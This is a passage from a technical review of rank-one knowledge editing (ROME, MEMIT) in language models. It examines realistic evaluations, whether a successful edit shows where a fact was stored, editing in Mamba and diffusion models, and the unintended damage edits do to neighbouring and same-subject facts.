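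The results for free text were more mixed. Fifteen volunteers compared passages about 50 false facts from ROME, constrained fine-tuning and the unedited model. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than constrained fine-tuning's, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. After an edit that made the hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player, ROME's model wrote that his weakness was his fastball, and all three raters ranked its text best for both consistency and fluency. After an edit that made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, a prompt about the language spoken there produced a passage about China's economic slowdown. Meng and colleagues' automatic fluency measure, which detects repetition, had shown almost no loss.

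### Scoring with realistic generation

The 2022 scores come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, not from asking an edited model a question and reading its reply. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes by testing six editors, including the corrected version of ROME that uses one key consistently, on three newer models.

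After 2022, most editing papers adopted a stricter test than CounterFact's, but one that still helps the model. The evaluator gives the model the same prompt used for the edit, with no other context. If the answer has several tokens, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, which is called teacher forcing. The evaluator then cuts off the output at the length of the right answer and counts the share of tokens that match. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, the prompt includes task instructions, the model continues from its own output until it stops naturally, and another language model judges the whole answer.

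They ran both tests on zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions from standard question-answering benchmarks. On QAEdit, they scored each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before the edit. These are ROME's single-edit results on two of the sets, in percent, with the older test first and the realistic test second.

| Model | Set | Edited question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
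| Llama-2 7B chat | CounterFact | 99.6 → 83.6 | 45.2 → 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | CounterFact | 96.5 → 86.6 | 46.6 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | CounterFact | 99.9 → 87.7 | 42.2 → 49.1 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | QAEdit | 95.5 → 58.5 | 74.4 → 41.1 |
| Mistral 7B | QAEdit | 84.5 → 55.5 | 73.5 → 43.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | QAEdit | 98.7 → 69.1 | 86.5 → 57.0 |

On CounterFact, ROME's edits still work most of the time for the edited question. The drop is modest partly because the answers are so short. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that 20,534 of 20,877 CounterFact targets are a single token for Llama-3, and teacher forcing doesn't help with a one-token answer. Even under the older test, the paraphrase scores of 42% to 49% are about half of the 96.4% from 2022. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from requiring the model to produce the new answer, not just give it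 a higher probability than the old one.

The drop is much larger on QAEdit, and Yang and colleagues traced its causes on 3,000 questions with Llama-3. ROME scored 98.5% under the older test. Adding task instructions to the prompt reduced this to 93.0%, ending teacher forcing to 85.1%, and replacing token matching with a judge to 78.3%. Letting the model stop by itself cut the score to 55.6%, lower than the 69.1% for the full set. Edited models often gave the right answer, then repeated it or added something false. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first physics laureate, then repeated his name over and over.

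Continuing to generate text after a correct answer is a real fault in an editor, but it is weak evidence about whether the layer has stored the new pair. The problem isn't specific to rank-one updates, since fine-tuning lost even more from natural stopping when the prompt had no instructions, falling from 100% to 20.2%. The paraphrase scores are more relevant to the linear-memory account. QAEdit pairs "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Different words come before the subject in the two questions, so the keys at "Stern" differ, and the leak ratio between them may be well below 1.

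Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 38.5% on QAEdit with Llama-2, against about 96% in earlier work. That average understates how well ROME holds up, because it includes GRACE and WISE, two editors that add components outside the original weights and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% on the same questions and 41.1% on the paraphrases. But it no longer has the clear lead it had in 2022, since a fine-tuning method scored 61.1% and 56.0%. These figures are for single edits. After 1,000 successive ROME edits, the success rate under realistic evaluation was 0.1% on each of the three models.

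### The same recipe in other architectures

If rank-one edits work because transformer MLPs are where facts are stored, they should work less well in a model without MLPs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applies them to Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Each Mamba layer is a single block with no separate MLP. One input matrix feeds the path that brings in information from earlier tokens, and another feeds a gate. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry and passes the product through an output matrix to the residual stream.

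The tracing used 400 facts and replaced each subject with another (Pelé for Michael Jordan, for example) instead of adding noise, which can produce internal states that don't occur with ordinary text. Mamba showed strong effects in the early and middle layers at the last subject token, as GPT-2 XL had. So did Pythia, a transformer of the same size as Mamba, so the pattern does not depend on noise. But Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component in Mamba that, like the MLPs in transformers, mattered at the subject but not at the end of the prompt.

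On 2,000 CounterFact records, ROME edits to any of the three matrices still scored well over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix gave the best results, while edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers and edits to the other input matrix generalized poorly in early layers. The two input matrices don't write directly to the residual stream. Their outputs first pass through further nonlinear steps, and their key is an ordinary state vector rather than a pattern of MLP activations. ROME's predecessor had already edited convolutional layers in image generators.

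This breadth makes the edits less useful as evidence about storage. The formula works on any matrix on a path from the subject to the answer if the matrix receives a distinctive key and later layers respond to its output. Three matrices in one block might each store part of a fact, but the edits don't show that they do.

Sen Sharma and colleagues instead speculated that any model that reads text from left to right has to recall facts at the end of the subject, because that is the earliest point at which it can recognise the whole name. Masked diffusion language models offer a way to test this, because they fill in masked tokens in any order and each token can draw on the text after it as well as before it.

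*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of the same size. Tracing found the same early MLP site at the last subject token in all of them, though the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model and might have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA was trained from scratch, so localized recall does not require left-to-right processing.

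MEMIT, the batch version of ROME, also worked in the diffusion models when the new answer was a single token, but longer answers failed much more often than in the left-to-right models. The value search had optimized the answer with all of its tokens masked, whereas the model fills them in over several steps, so the search missed the partly filled answers in between. Including these partial answers in the search restored much of the performance, so the problem was how the editor chose the value, not where it made the edit.

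The key also looks different in these models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, October 2026) restored parts of LLaDA's first nine layers in combination. The first attention layer alone recovered 24% of the lost probability, the next eight MLPs alone 78%, and the two together 94%. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, the first attention layer kept 84% of its effect. So the key at "Needle" depends on how the question is worded, and the subject has no single key.

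They then measured the leak ratio, which they called trigger strength, for 1,000 edits to LLaDA, made using ROME with a key averaged over surrounding contexts. Paraphrases received about 0.61 of the written change. Reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, received 0.08, and the model answered 22.5% of them correctly, compared with 22.4% without the edit. Adding a second key on the object's side raised the ratio for reversed questions to 0.56 and accuracy to 42.0%. CounterFact prompts about neighbouring subjects received only 0.03.

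These figures fit the linear-memory prediction that an edit's reach depends on how keys overlap. But the ratio alone doesn't determine behaviour. When Guo and colleagues improved the editor by fitting one value to many partly masked versions of the statement, the ratio for paraphrases stayed at 0.61 to 0.62, but the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled.

### Written facts and learned facts

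Even where ROME works well, GPT-2 XL assigns much higher probabilities to the facts it writes than to facts learned in pretraining. In the tracing sample, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0% for facts it recalled correctly. After a ROME edit, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 points on the edited prompt. The search for the value vector favors such large gaps because its loss keeps falling as the new answer becomes more probable. The gap shrinks to 62.7 points on paraphrases, but the new answer is still far more probable than the average correct answer in the tracing sample.

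ROME also writes the fact into one layer, whereas restoring any single MLP output in the traces had almost no effect. If pretraining had stored "Seattle" the way ROME stores "Paris", some layer should have stood out. It seems more likely that recall builds up over many layers and that ROME adds one signal strong enough to outweigh their contributions.

The edits therefore show that an MLP layer can store a new fact as a key–value pair, and that the model often still recalls the fact when the prompt is reworded, while most neighbouring facts stay intact. Showing that pretraining also stores facts this way would require separate evidence.

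## Does a successful edit show where a fact was stored?

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, and ROME's edits to one of them worked, but this does not show that the old facts were stored there. An edit at layer 18 can produce "Paris" either by replacing a "Seattle" stored in that layer or by overriding a "Seattle" that comes from elsewhere, and the edited model gives the same answer in both cases.

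### The controls that the inference needs

To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to make the same edit at other sites. If it works as well at layer 5 as at layer 18, its success at layer 18 is not evidence that the fact was stored at that layer in particular. The experimenter also has to make the comparison separately for each fact, because Meng and colleagues found agreement only between the average results of tracing and editing.

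Each site should also get the best edit available there, because an editor designed for one site may do badly at others for reasons unrelated to storage. Finally, the experimenter should check whether success depends on what the weights contained, for example by repeating the procedure on random weights. Claim (a) implies that a rank-one change can write a value into a random matrix, so an edit that works regardless of what the weights contained can't show what was stored there.

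### Editing 652 facts at nine layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ran the first two of these controls on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. From about a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers by restoring five neighbouring layers at a time and measuring the share of the lost probability that returned. They then used ROME to insert a false object at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, resetting the weights between edits.

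The rewrite score measures an edit's success as the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. If an edit takes "Paris" from 20% to 90%, the score is 0.7/0.8, or about 88%. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default layer in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many of the 652 facts the tracing effect was largest outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

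Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the pooled results. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance to 94.8%.

The result held for GPT-2 XL and for zsRE, when restoring ten layers at a time, and when counting only the effect at the last subject token. It also held for a localization method that sets clean states to zero instead of restoring them in a corrupted run. Tracing still added only 0.2 points for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which is evidence against the explanation that most facts are spread so widely that every layer holds a part.

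### Five versions of the editing problem

Tracing recovers a true answer from a corrupted prompt, and inserting a false fact is not quite the reverse of that. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more editing problems, some closer to tracing. They used four editors on each problem: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column shows how much more of the variance in rewrite scores tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, for the editor where this increase was largest.

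| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false object probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model answer the clean prompt as it answers the corrupted one | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true object improbable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true object more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make the true object probable when noise corrupts the subject | 3.2 |

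Tracing was almost no help for erasure, which is surprising because deleting an old fact should be easier at the layer that stores it, even if a new fact can be written at any layer. Fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, gave the largest gain, but only with fine-tuning. With ROME, the gain was 0.3 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. On this view, a single edit can override what five or ten other layers add to the residual stream. They acknowledge a difficulty with this view, which is that earlier work found that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the depth at which information enters the stream ought to matter.

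### Was there anything left for tracing to explain?

The rewrite score is above 96% almost everywhere, so there is little variation to predict. The layer-only regression missed it by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the variance that the regression explained probably comes from the gap between layer 28 and the others. That gap exists because ROME writes its value at the last subject token, and no attention layer comes after layer 28 to carry the value to the end of the prompt. Hase and colleagues tuned their editors to score no higher than 99%, which leaves little more room for variation.

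So the 0.1 points are weak evidence that tracing is uninformative. A fairer test needs a score with room to vary, and the paper's appendix contains two. The paraphrase score measures the same rise in probability on reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score measures how little the new object's probability changes for similar subjects. These are the percentages of variance explained for ROME on error injection.

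| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the three | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

The choice of layer leaves more than 70% of the variance in paraphrase scores unexplained, and tracing accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that. This effect is statistically significant and much larger than 0.1 points, but it is still small. A gain in explained variance also doesn't show whether the relationship is positive or negative. For the mean of the three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers, so part of the gain may come from facts that were harder to edit where tracing placed them.

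The ceiling in edit scores makes it hard to judge tracing, but it doesn't justify inferring where a fact was stored from a successful edit. If ROME can insert the same false fact at layer 5, 13 or 25 with near-perfect scores, then its success at any one of them is no evidence that the original fact was stored there.

The regressions are also limited because they contain no term for the fact itself, and some facts may be easier to edit than others at every layer. Comparing each fact's best editing layer with its best tracing layer would be a more direct test.

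### The best possible edit at a random site

Hase and colleagues used the same editors at every layer. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best edit at each site and found that this can reverse the conclusion. They studied truthfulness rather than individual facts, and their sites were attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

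Wang and Veitch started from a published method called inference-time intervention. It trains a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to separate true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads where the classifier does best, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs while the model writes. They applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and scored the model's answers to a set of misleading questions for both truthfulness and informativeness. Intervening on the 16 chosen heads worked far better than intervening on 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that truthfulness is located in particular heads.

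Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with an optimized one, which made true answers more probable relative to false ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads now steered the model about as well as fine-tuning the attention outputs of the whole network. But editing random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well, and the chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch also optimized edits for 24 single heads drawn at random. Five of these matched the fine-tuning, and the classifier had done well on none of the five.

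These edits change activations rather than weights, but the two kinds of edit are closely related. Wang and Veitch found each edit by training a rank-one change to the attention layer's output matrix, then interpreted that change as a vector added to the heads' activations. The vector's strength depends on the current activations, just as the effect of a ROME edit depends on the key. Their procedure restricts the added vector to the chosen heads, but its strength can depend on all 32 heads in the layer, so a "single-head" edit is not necessarily local to one head.

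The experiment tested attention heads and truthfulness, which differ greatly from MLP layers and facts about landmarks, and a general behaviour may be easier to steer from anywhere than a single fact. Still, it is a clear counterexample to the inference that a successful edit shows where a fact was stored. A site can be the best under a fixed editing method and beat random sites, yet lose its advantage when every site gets a good edit.

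### How an edit can work where nothing was stored

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' result. Activation patching, of which causal tracing is one version, runs a model on one prompt while replacing some internal state with its value from another prompt. Researchers often patch a single direction of a state instead of the whole vector, hoping to find the direction that represents one feature. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed in a layer that plays no part in the task.

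Suppose a layer has keys with two entries, and its output matrix is $W = (0 \;\; 1)$, so the output is the second entry. Let the Colosseum's key be $(1, 0)$ and the Eiffel Tower's be $(-1, 0)$. The output is 0 for both, so the layer doesn't distinguish them. Now suppose we patch the Eiffel Tower's key along $q = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so that its component in this direction matches the Colosseum's. The component rises from $-1/\sqrt{2}$ to $1/\sqrt{2}$, which adds $(1, 1)$ to the key, giving $(0, 1)$. The output is now 1. If later layers treat a positive output as a signal for "Rome", the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Replacing the whole key with the Colosseum's would have left the output at 0.

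The patch combines two unrelated directions. The first entry separates the subjects but doesn't affect $W$'s output, while the second can change the output but is normally the same for both subjects. A real output matrix has many directions like the first that a patch could use. In GPT-2 XL, it maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600, so it sends at least three quarters of the key dimensions to zero.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall. By patching along an optimized direction, they could often make a model assign one subject's object to another subject. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that $W$ maps to zero, and patching the whole key barely changed the model's preference between the two objects.

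A rank-one edit can do the same thing permanently. In the example, adding $(1 \;\; 0)$ to $W$ gives $(1 \;\; 1)$, which returns 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Eiffel Tower. The edit makes the output depend on a direction that the matrix used to ignore, without replacing anything.

To see whether ROME works like this, Makelov and colleagues tried to imitate each ROME edit by changing activations and leaving the weights alone. Write the edit's contribution to the output at key $k$ as $(u \cdot k)\,d$, where $d = v_* - Wk_*$ is the change at the edited key. The imitation replaces $k$ with $k - (q \cdot k)\,q$, which changes the output by $-(q \cdot k)\,Wq$. The two agree if $Wq$ points along $d$ and $-(q \cdot k)$ is proportional to $u \cdot k$ with the right constant. The best choice has the form

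$$q = \alpha\, W^{+}d + n, \qquad Wn = 0.$$

The first part produces the output direction. The second part, $n$, does not affect it, so $n$ can be chosen to make the imitation respond to the same keys as the edit.

In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the imitation closely matched ROME in rewrite scores, the keys that trigger it, and the total change to the layer's output. Without $n$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Makelov and colleagues conclude that ROME can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer held the fact. They expect such pathways in most MLP layers between the point where a model identifies a subject and the point where it uses that information. In a separate task about which of two people receives an object, they found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

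The match has limits. ROME normally edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, just below the range of layers where the imitation was close. The comparison also covered only the edited prompt and the overall disturbance. Makelov and colleagues say they would have liked to test related facts too.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They take a small network from the original paper that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units, with activations $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Patching the third unit to change the input from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but removing the part of the patched direction that has no effect on the output reduces this to 1.8. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the third unit would therefore be an illusion, even though it carries the number. Activations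 normally vary in directions that don't affect the output, so a faithful direction will usually have a part that doesn't affect it either.

This is a good objection to treating a large ignored part as proof that a direction is spurious. It weakens the result about removing $n$, since some dependence on $n$ is expected. It doesn't affect the finding that patching the whole key does almost nothing, and it doesn't justify inferring where a fact was stored from a successful edit. Makelov and colleagues accept that an edit may legitimately open a new pathway, because its purpose is to change the model. In this case, they use "illusion" to mean the belief that ROME's success shows the fact was in the edited layer.

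### What tracing did get right

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. If so, edits should work at all of them, which is consistent with the flat scores in the middle of GPT-J. The scores at layers 1 and 25 are harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because those layers lie well outside the middle. If the middle layers are interchangeable, tracing can at best identify a broad region, and a successful edit can't narrow it further.

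Tracing was better at identifying which token to edit than which layer. Edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the last subject token, as the traces suggested. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with identifying this token, although they note that nobody had tested this fact by fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a similar comparison for MEMIT in two diffusion models. Edits were most effective at the last subject token, still strong at the first, and much weaker at tokens after the subject. They succeeded over a wide range of layers, and the best range overlapped the traced one but did not match it, so the experimenters chose which layers to edit by measuring edits directly.

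*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects, and presents this as evidence that tracing is a useful guide. In the audio part of the model, however, the edits for both candidate words used the same layers, 27 to 29, so the comparison was only between words. In the text part, the word and the layers changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The results therefore support tracing as a guide to which word to edit more than to which layer.

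The choice of token may be easier to explain. A rank-one edit needs a key that identifies the subject and a way for the change to reach the answer, and the last token of a name is a natural place to find both. That would make it the best place to edit even if the original fact were stored elsewhere.

Choosing a single layer by tracing looks unreliable even for one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and layer 12 with a third wording. The first two prompts are identical up to "Tower", so in a model that processes text from left to right, every MLP output at that token is the same for both. The difference must come from what the model does after that token. This is one fact, but it illustrates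 how a trace can depend on how the model uses a stored property as well as on where the property is stored.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing traced layers with a crude default, editing the last three layers, in a Gemma 3 model. It uses a different type of editor, in which trained networks produce the weight changes. Success on the edited input was 95.2% with traced layers and 94.8% with the default. Traced layers did better on a harder test of generalization (75.0% against 70.9%) but worse on the matching test of specificity (17.4% against 19.8%). As in Hase and colleagues' appendix, tracing helps more on harder measures than on the edited prompt, and the gain is modest.

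### When the location is right and the edit still fails

One possible explanation for these results is that tracing is a bad way to find the relevant site. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, started from a site with much better support. They studied small language-model agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. In each of five model families, they found a depth at which changing the internal state along one direction turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions. Random directions changed at most one case in any family.

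Zavattari and colleagues then trained a small weight change restricted to the layers around that site, and compared it with ordinary training on the same corrections. The restricted change did consistently better in one family and worse in three, and the result in the fifth varied between runs. They had set a rule in advance to predict where the restricted change would do better, but it failed on a new family, and so did a revised version. The behaviour is a decision, not a fact, and all five families are modest in size, but the experiment shows that a site can control a behaviour without being the best place to change the weights behind it.

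### When the aim is to remove the old fact

Location may matter more if the test is whether the old fact is gone. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish components that look up a fact about a subject from those that extract the answer at the end of the prompt. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so they expected it to favour extraction components. For 1,567 athletes, they found the lookup layers by training classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state and choosing the MLPs where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they chose the MLPs that influenced the answer mainly through the extraction components.

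Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them to name the wrong sport for athletes. Edits guided by causal tracing trained about as many weights as the lookup edits. On multiple-choice questions, which the training had not used, the lookup edits produced the new sport more often than any alternative, by more than 40%. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

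This is the best evidence here that a fact's location affects an edit, and it also confirms Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But the advantage of editing the lookup layers is uneven. When the task was to relabel every player of one sport as a golfer, most approaches performed about equally. The retraining test could distinguish the approaches only in the task with selected athletes. Wherever the edit was made, the forgotten facts were too easy to recover in the golf task and too hard to recover in CounterFact.

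None of these edits were rank-one. Guo and colleagues used gradient descent on several MLP layers at once, and allowed it to change the input, gate and output matrices of each MLP. Their results support the lookup layers as a place to edit facts, but they don't show that the output matrix in particular stores those facts.

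## Which facts does an edit change by mistake?

A rank-one edit can change facts it was not meant to change. The linear-memory account makes two fairly precise predictions about this damage, one for other subjects and one for other facts about the edited subject.

### What the formula predicts

An edit shifts the layer's output at any other key by the leak ratio times $d = v_* - Wk_*$, the change at the edited key. Damage to other subjects should therefore grow with the overlap between their whitened keys and the edited subject's. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also push Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, towards Paris if their whitened keys overlap.

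The model computes the key at "Needle" before it reads the relation, so the key is the same vector in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle was designed by". We can therefore predict, without measuring any overlap, that the layer adds the same new value whether the question is about the city, the architect or the height.

Later layers can distinguish these facts even though the edited matrix can't. By the end of the second prompt, the model has processed "was designed by", and the attention heads that retrieve the designer may ignore $d$. ROME does little to encourage this, because its value search includes only one other prompt about the subject ("The Space Needle is a").

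Text that only mentions the subject also triggers the edit. In "The Space Needle opened in 1962. The Louvre is in", the key at "Needle" triggers it fully, even though the prompt is about the Louvre's location. The edit harms the prediction only if attention at the end of the prompt draws information from "Needle".

### Neighbouring subjects

A single edit mostly leaves facts about other subjects unchanged, as Meng and colleagues found for neighbouring subjects in CounterFact. The linear account can explain this if different subjects usually have very different keys.

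Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 examples. Keys for the same subject in a statement, a question and an instruction had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, while keys for different subjects had a similarity of about 0.04. They conclude that editors don't need the key covariance $C$, since an edit built with the identity matrix instead wouldn't change the output for keys at right angles to the edited one. The leak ratio between keys of equal length is then their cosine similarity, so a typical other subject would receive about 4% of the change.

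An average over pairs of subjects can hide the few pairs whose keys overlap heavily. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, compared whitened keys in Llama-2 and found high overlap between some subjects, including Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. They call such pairs unrelated, but both men are famous basketball players, the kind of pair that should interfere if the linear account is right.

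CounterFact may contain few pairs of facts with similar keys, since two facts can share an old answer without having similar keys. In diffusion-model measurements by Guo, Mao and Guo, CounterFact's neighbours received only about 3% of the edit's change. The formula predicts little damage at that level, which matches the benchmark results, but this agreement isn't evidence of what happens when the overlap is large.

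The zsRE benchmark is worse for detecting unintended changes. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) compared the benchmark's answers to 2,000 of its specificity questions with those of an unedited Llama-3 8B, and only about 33% agreed. On the other questions, the model's answer differed from the benchmark's even before an edit, so comparing the two afterward can't show whether the edit preserved the model's answer.

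Whether an answer changes also depends on more than overlap. Yan and colleagues derived a limit on the whitened overlap $k^T C^{-1} k_*$, the numerator of the leak ratio, below which an edit should not change another subject's answer. The limit rises with the correct answer's lead over the new one and falls with the size of the written value. A fact whose correct answer has only a small lead may therefore change at an overlap that would not change a fact with a large lead. The derivation assumes that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. It also covers the worst case, so a subject whose overlap exceeds the limit can still keep its answer if the change points in a direction that doesn't affect that answer.

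In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) found that repeating an edit produces more of the intended change but also more damage to neighbouring facts, which is consistent with the role of the value's size. They call this damage OverEdit, as when moving production of the iPad from Apple to Honda also moves the iPhone 11. They wrote about 1,000 CounterFact facts at a time into GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, then repeated the procedure to correct the edits that had not fully taken. After four rounds, efficacy rose from 79.0% to 99.7%, while specificity fell from 75.0% to 68.7% (both scores count only the model's top answer).

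They then added a term to the value search that applies the same change to the state of one neighbouring subject and rewards values that leave the neighbour's answer unchanged. In a comparison on 739 facts, this raised GPT-2 XL's specificity from 52% to 86%, while generalization fell only from 38% to 36%. The term acts only on the value, so an editor can protect neighbours even if their keys still overlap with the edited subject's. These are batch edits, which also interfere with one another. The method failed in one setting, when Llama-2 was edited with PMET, a relative of MEMIT. The model broke down and specificity fell from 70% to 26%.

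### Other facts about the edited subject

An edit does much more damage to other facts about the edited subject. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made single edits from a set of 1,683 facts and asked the edited model about an unrelated property of the same subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the test prompt might be "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new object, here New York.

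After a ROME edit, GPT-J's pass rate fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. On these prompts, the edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%. It often continued with "New York" whatever the question was.

Wang and colleagues also tested neighbours both in the usual way and with the edited statement before the prompt ("Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in"). The table gives pass rates in percent before and after a ROME edit.

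| Model | Neighbours | Neighbours, after the edited statement | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 82.4 → 80.3 | 62.0 → 30.4 | 79.7 → 11.9 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 87.2 → 82.2 | 64.3 → 52.2 | 92.7 → 29.4 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 80.6 → 72.7 | 58.3 → 8.8 | 83.8 → 15.1 |

In two of the three models, the damage is greatest when the key is the same as the edited one, as the linear account predicts. GPT-NeoX is a partial exception, because mentioning the subject did about as much harm as asking about it.

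Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with smaller losses in *Relation Also Knows*. They used only facts whose true answer was the unedited model's top prediction, so every model started at 100%. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL still preferred the true answer in 41.1% of cases, GPT-J in 48.5% and Llama-2 in 53.6%. GPT-J's figure is higher than Wang and colleagues' 11.9%, probably because the true answers to these facts started with a larger lead over the alternatives.

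Some unintended changes are consistent with the intended one. When Liu and colleagues used ROME to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the edit also changed his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua. The value search seems to have found a vector that changes several of Messi's attributes to Chinese ones.

These results also change how we should interpret the high generalization scores. After ROME edits, GPT-J ranked the new answer above the old one on 99.6% of paraphrases. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can do well on this test by giving the new object whenever the subject appears, whatever the relation. A model that answered "Paris" to every question about the Space Needle would score perfectly on efficacy and generalization, and CounterFact's tests on neighbouring subjects would not detect the error.

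A second edit to the same subject can undo the first. If ROME changes the Space Needle's city and then its architect, both edits use the same key. ROME's formula makes the layer return exactly the second value for that key, so the first new fact survives only if the second value also encodes it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) calls this setting same-subject editing and warns that editing methods that treat each fact in isolation miss it.

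One solution is to find a single value that produces all the new facts. In their 2026 study of key similarity, Liu and colleagues added random noise to such values and measured how much they could add while the model still gave the right answer at least 90% of the time. The noise could reach an average length of 92.9 for a value that produced one fact, but only 23.3 for a value that produced several facts about one subject. The gradients for different relations were also nearly at right angles, so a step towards one fact does almost nothing for the others. These edits used MEMIT and a variant of it, but the same constraint applies to ROME, because one key can return only one value.

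### Prompts that only mention the subject

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, were the first to measure what happens when the edited subject appears elsewhere in the prompt. They had noticed that after ROME edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre. They call such associations "loud facts".

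The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's neighbour prompts. Suppose the edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The original test asks the model to complete a sentence about Montesquieu's native language. The new test states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English before giving the same unfinished sentence. The model passes if "French" is more probable than "English". The tested methods were ROME, MEMIT with one edit at a time, and constrained fine-tuning.

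| Model | Editor | CounterFact (%) | CounterFact+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
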